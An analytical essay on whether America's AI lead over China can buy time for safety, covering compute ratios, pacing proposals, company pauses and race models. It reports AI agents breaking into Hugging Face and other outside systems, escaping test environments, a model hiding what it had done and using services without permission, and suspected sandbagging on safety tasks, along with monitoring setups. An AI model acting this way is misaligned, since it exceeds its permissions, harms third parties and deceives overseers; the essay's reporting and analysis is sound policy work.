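| 95% | 3% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.07% | 0.6% |

Nine copies of a model that gets 95 percent of steps right do worse than one copy of a model that gets 99 percent right. Matching that one copy takes 24 copies of the 95 percent model, or about 1,000 copies of a model that gets 90 percent right. On long tasks, having nine times as many copies can therefore make up for only a small difference in reliability. Real copies also do worse than the table shows, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

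Running more copies of a model may not help much in security. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders have missed, and adding copies of the defenders' model won't help if it can't recognise that kind of flaw. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 turned none of the browser flaws into working attacks of the most serious kind, and nine times as many copies might still have failed. Under Lanchester's square law, greater numbers give an advantage only when every unit can aim at the enemy, and defenders can't do that until they detect the attack.

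If the two sides' models are equally good, running nine times as many copies should help the defenders a lot, because they can search their own software for flaws before an attacker does. Chan and colleagues think that defence could advance as fast as attack in cybersecurity, because AI can do most of the work on both sides. They are more worried about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. More AI defenders would do little to speed up manufacturing or vaccination.

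The United States currently has better models and more chips, so its defenders would usually have the advantage in both. A particular defender could still be weaker than its attacker, for example if a hospital relied on a cheap older model and the attacker had stolen a frontier one.

### China's plan to win by applying AI

The value of AI workers depends on the work they are given. The main objection to Heim and Parrack is that China is trying to win by using AI better, not by having more of it. Astral Codex Ten divides the race into compute, models and applications, and China plans to lead in applications.

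Kyle Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are more interested in using AI to improve manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services than in building AI that matches humans at everything. They are pursuing this under a national program called AI Plus. Meta-Guide's *China's accelerated rise in AI power and global competition* gives the program's targets as more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Such targets are a poor measure of how useful the AI will be, since a company can adopt an agent and barely use it.

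Chinese companies also give away strong models, which helps the models spread. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads. The bank JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that the best models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and China as betting that wide adoption and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more.

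Factories and robots are the most convincing part of the Chinese plan. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, according to *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. The robot maker Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the car makers Xiaomi and NIO are testing humanoid robots on their assembly lines. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. Robots also share parts with electric cars, phones and batteries, which China already mass-produces. American companies lead in self-driving cars and have some of the best models for controlling robots, but Chan doubts that they can scale up production as China can.

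Using AI widely also takes chips, which is the best reply to the objection. A camera that checks parts on a production line may need only a small model, but agents that do office work for hundreds of millions of people would need enormous amounts of compute. China's plan therefore depends on compute, the resource it is shortest of. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

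Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution used to think China was better placed in the long run, because it had more electricity, more researchers and a more coordinated effort to use AI throughout its economy. He has changed his mind over the past year, mainly because the gap in compute keeps widening. He expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones, and notes that Beijing restricts purchases of Nvidia chips to make companies buy domestic ones. He also mentions weak consumption and entrepreneurs' fear of the state, which could slow adoption. But 84 percent of Chinese people in a Stanford survey were optimistic about AI, more than twice the American share.

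Which strategy works better may depend on how much AI research accelerates. If it accelerates as much as Chan and colleagues think possible, the country with more compute could gain a large lead in models before China's factories have made much use of AI. But a country can't benefit fully from new designs for robots, drugs or weapons until it has tested and built them. If AI speeds up testing and production only a little, American AI systems could produce designs faster than American factories can use them, and China's manufacturing would be a greater advantage.

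## How much time for safety a lead can buy

To use a lead for safety, a developer has to know how long the lead is, stay ahead while slowing down, and make its AI safer in the time it gains. Critics of pacing can accept every figure about chips and still doubt that a developer can do all three. The gap between American and Chinese models has averaged about seven months since 2023, so the calculations below assume a seven-month lead.

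### Whether the leader knows how far ahead it is

American developers can observe their Chinese rivals fairly well. Chinese companies often release models soon after finishing them and publish the weights, so American testers can quickly try them on unpublished tasks. Large data centers are also hard to hide from satellites, which limits how much compute a secret project could use.

The length of a lead depends on the task. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind in cyber tasks. Forecasts are less reliable than measurements. Kimi K3 arrived about half a year before analysts expected a Chinese model that strong, an error nearly as large as the lead itself. A Chinese government project might also keep its best model secret.

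A cautious leader would therefore plan around the shortest lead that fits the evidence. If the estimated lead is four to ten months, the leader can count on only four, or on none if a rival may have stolen its model weights. American developers can be fairly confident that they are ahead of China, but they don't know the size of their lead to within a few weeks, and some of the proposals below differ by only that much.

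### What safety costs in compute

Safety work can take chips or calendar time, and chips are usually much cheaper to give up. A developer that permanently gives up a share x of its compute is like a follower chasing the developer it would otherwise have been, so the lead-time formula gives the delay:

delay in years = −ln(1 − x) ÷ ln(G)

G is the yearly growth in effective compute, as before.

| Compute given up | Delay if G = 4.5 | Delay if G = 13.5 | Delay if G = 50 |
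|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| 10% | 26 days | 15 days | 10 days |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 3.2 months | 2.1 months |

This delay does not grow over time. The developer's remaining compute grows by the same factor as its total compute would have, so a year later the developer is still the same number of days late.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gets a similar result from a more detailed model. It covers the period between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, compute doubles every six months. Halving the compute for capability research slows that research by 29 percent and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. If compute didn't grow, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches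 the later stages.

In a software-only takeoff, however, the delay would keep growing.

A developer can also move chips from serving customers to safety work, which delays no capability in Gan's model. In his main example, safety's share of compute rises from 5 to nearly 15 percent, customers' share falls from 45 to 35 percent, and capability research keeps its 50 percent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, calls such a rule a safety floor. The model takes the supply of chips as given, but a company that serves fewer customers may be able to afford fewer chips later.

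Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the best-known American safety bills would cost AI companies little. He started with the budgets of two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, which he put at $5 million a year for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that he expected GPT-6 to cost to train. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the true cost to about 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for possible later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. The combined 2 percent would reduce a tenfold compute lead to 9.8-fold, a difference of days.

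Alexander thinks chip exports matter far more. By the same formula, a fall in the compute ratio from 10:1 to 2:1 would shorten the lead by 5 to 13 months.

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (Strange Loop Canon), Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but thinks a budget is the wrong measure of the burden rules impose. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in its legal department, and Krishnan argues that the department burdens the business by far more than that. Safety rules could similarly make AI researchers slower at trying things out. He thinks the outcome also depends on how fast AI research accelerates and how quickly China can catch up.

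If Krishnan is right, part of what looks like lost compute is really lost time. Rules that made all research 10 percent slower would set a developer back 1.2 months every year. At that rate, a seven-month lead would still last almost six years. If the rules made research 30 percent slower, it would last about two. Krishnan gives no estimate for AI companies, and his Facebook example is an impression, not a measurement. Alexander's conclusion therefore looks sound for the bills he discussed, but it could be wrong for a much heavier system of approvals.

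### What safety costs in calendar time

If a developer stopped all progress for 90 days before each new generation of models while its rival carried on, a seven-month lead would run out during the third pause. With 60-day pauses, it would run out during the fourth.

Amodei's proposals are milder than this. In his September essay, he proposed three steps that he hoped would gain "an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically capable. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with almost as much access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

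In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again rejected a general pause but proposed a legal speed limit on using AI to build better AI. Developers would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

During a waiting period, research would continue with the previous AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated the effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, because the previous AI model is only slightly weaker than the new one. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay it by 37 days.

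Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, got similar results, estimating that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. His estimates aren't independent of Gould and Bostock's, since both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

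A delay that uses up little of a lead also gains little time for safety. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed training a model. The delay lasted six weeks, but other research continued, and Lifland's model suggests that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Other proposals would cut research compute much more deeply. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of a developer's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In their example, the developer now uses 64 percent of its compute for this research. By the simple formula, a cut of that size causes a delay of four to twelve months, so their estimate is at the top of the range.

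The table compares these proposals with a seven-month lead, assuming that the rival doesn't slow down.

| Proposal | Delay | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that take 1 to 2% of compute | 1 to 5 days | Up to 2% |
| Wait of 14 days | 4 to 5 weeks | 13 to 17% |
| Half of research compute moved to safety | 2 to 6 months | 30 to 80% |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months | 50 to 70% |
| Research capped at 15% of compute | About a year | 170% |
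| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1 to 2 years | 170 to 340% |

The comparison is rough because the delays apply to different milestones. The American lead seems long enough for any proposed delay of up to 90 days, though a 90-day wait would use up about three of the four months that a cautious leader can count on. The lead is too short for the year or two that Amodei wants. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and that the United States therefore probably needs an agreement with China.

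### Whether the lead survives being spent

A slowdown in America would probably slow China as well. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse American methods to steal. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites two estimates by the AI Futures Project that are consistent with this: the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. The rival would therefore progress at a third to two-thirds of its present speed. This effect should be weak at first, because followers can still learn from models the leader has already released.

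Companies also have rivals at home, which is why Amodei wants them to coordinate. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) adds that a country that halts might later have to resume from a worse position. Leicht finds pacing more promising than a pause because a government can adjust the speed as it learns more.

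Parrack makes the most optimistic case. He would limit the compute that American developers use for research while they continue to deploy AI. He argues first that this might not slow them down, because recklessness causes delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Those delays are about as long as the one a 14-day wait would cause, or longer, but nobody knows how many of these setbacks a slower pace would have prevented. Slower research would also give American companies time to protect their models and methods from spies.

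His main argument is that a developer keeps its chips when it slows its research, so it could use them to rebuild its lead. He expects 3.5 times the compute to make research 1.9 times as fast, which would let a leading American developer regain seven months of lead in about eight months.

Alternatively, the American developer could keep its lead. If the Chinese developer uses half its compute for research, the American one could use twice that amount and still need only 29 percent of its own. By Parrack's estimate of how research speed depends on compute, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese developer, so its lead would grow while it used the remaining 71 percent for safety, security and customers.

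A developer that now uses 64 percent of its compute for research would still be set back by two to six months at the start, because it would have to cut that share by more than half. Until AI does most of the research, a developer that gives up its lead can't rely on regaining it so quickly.

Parrack answers three objections, which have different weights:

- *China might pool its compute while the United States doesn't.* Google could match all of China's research and still afford to pace itself, but OpenAI might have little compute left for safety.
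- *Export controls might fail during the slowdown.* With loose export policy, the national ratio could fall from 9 to 1 to 3.6 to 1 in a year. If the ratio between individual developers fell in proportion, the American one would have only 1.4 times as much compute as its counterpart. Doing twice as much research as the Chinese developer would then take 71 percent of its compute instead of 29 percent.
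- *The United States might lose its lead by accident.* American developers can't match Chinese research precisely because nobody outside China knows how much compute it gets. If they noticed too late that they had fallen behind, the Chinese developers might by then have better AI researchers, and extra American chips might not make up for that.

The failure of export controls is the most serious of these problems, because Parrack's whole plan depends on the compute ratio. Amodei seems to agree. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei combined his call for pacing with requests to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. An accidental loss of the lead is easier to guard against, because a developer could keep a few months of it in reserve and speed up again if tests showed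 the gap closing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Hal Brands, in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), adds that Washington would need to make a serious effort to ensure that China shows similar restraint.

### What the time would be used for

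Time makes AI safer only if researchers can do something useful with it. Amodei thinks they couldn't have done so in 2023, when an open letter proposed a pause. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world, and they weren't capable of much deception or of serious cyberattacks. Studying them to make later AI safe would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do behave in these ways, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

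Amodei also thinks there is little time left. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet. If so, the most useful time to slow down may be roughly the next seven months, about as long as the lead.

More compute can speed up some safety work. Researchers can train many versions of a model to find what causes a fault, or run thousands of copies in parallel to look for rare failures. But a fault that appears only after an agent has worked for three months won't appear in a 60-day test, however many copies run at once. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed number of days for safety testing before a company uses a new model internally for anything else.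 The period would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, because problems with swarms, long tasks and memory are hard to find quickly.

Gan's model quantifies this limit by assuming that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example when a developer studies models that customers already use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and raising it to 50 percent roughly doubles the speed. Nobody has measured these returns, so the figures rest on a plausible guess.

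We can use the same model to compare pausing with reallocating compute. It starts from the AI Futures Project's judgment that there is a 75 percent chance humans permanently lose control of AI, and assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce this to 40 percent. By Gan's equations, a seven-month pause would reduce it to about 54 percent. Taking compute from customers, and using more of it early on, would reduce it to 51 percent without delaying any capability. If these assumptions are even roughly right, a developer could gain as much safety by reallocating its compute as by giving up its whole lead.

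Gan finds that safety work is best done early because what researchers learn then protects against everything that comes later. In his main case, he assumes those lessons remain just as useful for much stronger models. Amodei, discussing 2023, says lessons from weak models may not carry over. If he is right, a developer should save some of its lead for safety work on models closer to the dangerous level.

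AI systems that do research might speed up safety work, but perhaps less than capability work. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of judgment in AI research. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at large scale, which researchers can test and AI can learn quickly. The second is judging whether a better score reflects something of real value, which is hard to measure and often requires real-world tests. Safety researchers constantly have to make the second kind of judgment, because a model can pass a safety test without being safe.

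His own model covers progress in capability, where the same difficulty gives safety researchers more time. In the model, AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything by June 2027 if it learns both kinds of judgment equally fast, but not until February 2029 if it learns to judge real value only a sixth as fast. That 20-month difference is almost three times a seven-month lead, so how fast AI research accelerates may matter more for safety than how far ahead the United States is.

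Some of the work needed for safety depends mainly on people, so a lead in chips does little to speed it up. Outside evaluators have to learn how a company works, security staff have to rebuild systems that spies could enter, and legislators have to write and debate laws.

Going slowly also has risks. In Gan's model, half of the danger at full speed comes from using powerful models, so that half grows with every month a developer spends at a dangerous level of capability. Slower research lengthens this exposure, and helps only if researchers learn enough in the meantime to outweigh the added risk.

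The rival's AI could cause a catastrophe too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another paper that uses this kind of model, treats a follower that doesn't slow down as a separate source of global danger, which only the follower's own safety knowledge reduces. In its main case, the danger from both countries ends once either one finishes, for example because the winner uses its AI to defend everyone. Without such a defence, extra months of safety work in America would do little to reduce the danger from an unsafe Chinese model. The leader could reduce that danger by sharing its safety methods, without losing much of its lead unless those methods also made models more capable.

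## Whether leading developers have used a lead for safety

These calculations assume that a developer with a lead would choose to use it for safety. A few developers have had the chance, and their record is mixed. A developer can withhold a finished model from the public or slow down work on the next one. Slowing down uses up the lead. Withholding a model costs revenue, but a developer that continues to use the model for its own research keeps its full lead in capability.

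### GPT-4 and a promise of compute

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. The company turned out to have a long lead, as American rivals took about a year to release anything as good and Chinese developers took 14 months. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour in the seven months before release, and the company trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests, the finished version was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for prohibited content.

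OpenAI could probably have waited longer. Forecasters it had hired predicted that delaying the release another six months would make a race between developers less likely, but OpenAI went ahead. In February, its partner Microsoft had already built an early version of the model into the Bing search engine, where it threatened some users.

In July 2023, while GPT-4 was still well ahead, OpenAI promised a new team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to study how to control AI much smarter than people. Because the amount was fixed, its share of OpenAI's compute would shrink as the total grew. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, the team's share would be about 3 percent after two years. By the delay formula, giving up 3 percent would set OpenAI back by about a week at most.

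The team apparently didn't get even that. Both of its leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, reported that the team had never received anything close to a fifth and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. This evidence is testimony rather than records of chip use, but the accounts agree. If they are right, OpenAI gave the chips to other teams even though it had a long lead and could have used some of it for safety with little sacrifice.

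### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest attempt so far to use a lead for safety. The company announced it on April 7, 2026, but didn't put it on sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never published a model's documentation without selling the model. Mythos Preview was broadly better than the two-month-old Opus 4.6, and much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models soon, so it gave early access to about 50 partners that maintain important software. Simon Willison, a programmer with no stake in the project, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

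By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects:

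| Open-source flaws by May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Serious, by Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Serious flaws patched | 75 |

If the unchecked flaws were serious as often as the checked ones, the scans had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, of which maintainers had fixed about 2 percent. Anthropic expected many more patches, because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it had probably missed some unannounced fixes. But it acknowledged that people couldn't keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code used the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks,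 so having staff who could change the code mattered more than having the best model.

Anthropic said many partners later used Mythos Preview to write patches as well. But Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The ledger and the May figures may not cover the same flaws, but in both cases most of the work remained undone.

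How long the head start lasted depends on when a rival had a comparable model. Mythos Preview still led the hacking test ExploitBench on May 22. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100 percent on that test according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, compared with the 57 percent CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Judged by this test, the partners had between six weeks and five months before the public could use a comparable rival model. An earlier OpenAI model may have matched Mythos Preview sooner, and OpenAI had Astra in-house by early August at the latest. Chinese developers were much further behind on this test, so the size of Anthropic's lead depended on OpenAI.

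A five-month lead gives maintainers the usual 90 days to fix a flaw, but only if someone reports it to them. In late May, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed flaws. The lead therefore gave useful time, mostly to large organisations with their own security staff.

Anthropic gave up sales to provide this time, but there is no sign that it slowed its research. By early June it was selling a newer model, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

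### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed its own development that summer without a clear lead over Anthropic. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped jobs in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed them one at a time as engineers made them safer. For two weeks, it also paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the measures and said they had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

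The company used the time to isolate risky jobs from the internet and from each other, and to extend its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. Automated detectors check every token and pass suspicious activity to more thorough AI investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute of the work it covers. If all work were monitored, a fixed supply of chips could do a sixth less of it, which would delay progress by 17 to 44 days at the growth rates used earlier.

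OpenAI separately slowed the release of its Astra model on August 7 because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached this level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later with stronger protections, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

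Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, quoted an OpenAI employee working on monitoring who was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks. But OpenAI published test results suggesting that Astra was better aligned than earlier models.

OpenAI couldn't count on Anthropic, its main rival, to wait. Days before OpenAI announced the training pause, Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause training its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

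In September, OpenAI paused training again after agents escaped another secure test environment, according to a Fortune report that Parrack cites. At the end of that month, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade planned for October. The model was supposed to work better without human help, but in internal tests it didn't follow instructions closely enough. It also hid what it had and hadn't done, and used outside services without asking (Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). By mid-November, Artificial Analysis was already ranking the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

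These decisions followed break-ins and bad test results. OpenAI would have had the same reasons to stop if it had been behind.

### What company policies promise

Anthropic's promise to delay now depends on what its competitors are doing. Until February 2026, its policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, if necessary by pausing. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

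The new commitments apply to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if automated research has doubled the rate of AI progress and is likely to speed it up further.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
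| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | It will delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |
| A careless competitor is level or ahead | No promise to delay, though it may choose to |

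This is close to a written promise to use a lead for safety, but it covers a narrow case. Anthropic has to be ahead of every competitor, so a seven-month lead over China isn't enough if OpenAI is a few weeks behind. A lead in chips doesn't count either, unless it means no rival will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as "significant", and concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

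If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the policy requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now commits to safety only when it leads, and could change its mind again. The table shows that this is a little too harsh, since Anthropic also promises to match careful competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could force an expensive pause. A promise that is easier to keep guarantees less, but it might make the company more honest about risk.

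Since April 2025, OpenAI has similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. OpenAI began rewriting these rules after the incidents of 2026, so it is uncertain how long this exception will last.

### Why developers have held back

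A comfortable lead could explain why OpenAI held back GPT-4 and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. Each company had a model that no rival had matched in public, so it risked relatively little by waiting. A lead can't explain why OpenAI stopped training in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI's alignment team didn't get the promised chips in 2023 despite the company's lead.

Fear of lawsuits and regulation fits OpenAI's pauses better. Its agents had got into several outside systems, including a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Parrack. Any company would have reason to stop and tighten security after that, whether or not it was ahead. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a scandal more expensive but sales harder to give up. Several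 of OpenAI's senior safety staff had already left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the company was making a genuine effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

Anthropic said it gave Mythos Preview to only a few customers because nobody had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A shortage of chips for serving users could also explain the decision, and outsiders don't have the figures to rule this out. A shortage doesn't explain OpenAI's training pauses, since the company already had the chips and chose not to use them for training.

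Holding a model back can also be good business. It keeps competitors from distilling the model, attracts attention, and gives large customers a reason to work closely with the developer. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, few customers would want an agent that hides what it has done. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it could skip an upgrade without much harm to its business.

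A handful of decisions by two American companies is too little evidence to tell these motives apart, especially as several motives often favour the same decision. The sample is also biased, because companies announce delays more readily than decisions not to delay. Still, OpenAI's pauses disprove the claim that competition makes any slowdown impossible, and what happened to its alignment team shows that a leader doesn't automatically use its lead for safety.

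No developer is known to have deliberately given up several months of capability while its rivals continued. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, and Anthropic's six-week delay affected only one model. The waiting periods that Amodei proposes would delay a company by months, so these cases are little evidence of whether one would accept them voluntarily.

If leading developers keep their strongest models internal, outsiders would struggle to tell whether they are using their lead for safety. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. They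 were also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A company that did so could be giving its safety researchers more time, or it could be using the model to build a stronger one.

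## Whether a lead slows a race or speeds it up

A lead could make AI safer even if its holder never deliberately uses the extra time for safety, because a company that isn't worried about its rivals has less reason to cut corners. But trying to gain or keep a lead may frighten a rival into speeding up. Economists have modelled both effects, and there is some evidence for each.

### Trading safety for speed

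*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A less capable team can therefore win by taking fewer precautions. For example, a team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.2 scores 0.3 and beats a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.2. The winner's AI has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

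Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff if it wins. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the follower is indifferent between the two:

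s − Δ = (1 − e) × s, so s = Δ ÷ e (up to a maximum of 1)

| Leader's capability gap (Δ) | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

In this model, a wider lead always makes the leader safer until it is completely safe, but enmity matters just as much. If a leader doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 in a way that also doubles its rival's enmity from 0.5 to 1, its safety stays at 0.4.

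Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely in the model. Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, and chance gives each a capability between 0 and 2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 percent, and if both know both capabilities, it is 42 percent. A team that knows neither has to choose one safety level for every race it might be in. The average gap in capability is two-thirds, so a small cut in safety would rarely change the winner, but it would add risk whenever the team won. When two teams know they are almost equal, a small cut decides the race, so each keeps cutting safety below the other's level until little is left.

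Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to this. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. They also warned that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

Their teams choose a safety level only once, so they can't react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology is beyond what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both race if the danger is low enough, but if it is high enough, endless racing is no longer stable because the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

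At intermediate levels of danger, the same lead can either slow the race or speed it up. A leader at the edge of what is safe can give up its lead by slowing down until the follower catches up, and then advance with it at the pace of safety research. This is worthwhile only if the leader expects the follower to slow down too once they are level. In one example, a leader whose rival will never slow down gets a payoff of 0.3448 from racing and 0.3396 from slowing down for a while, so it races.

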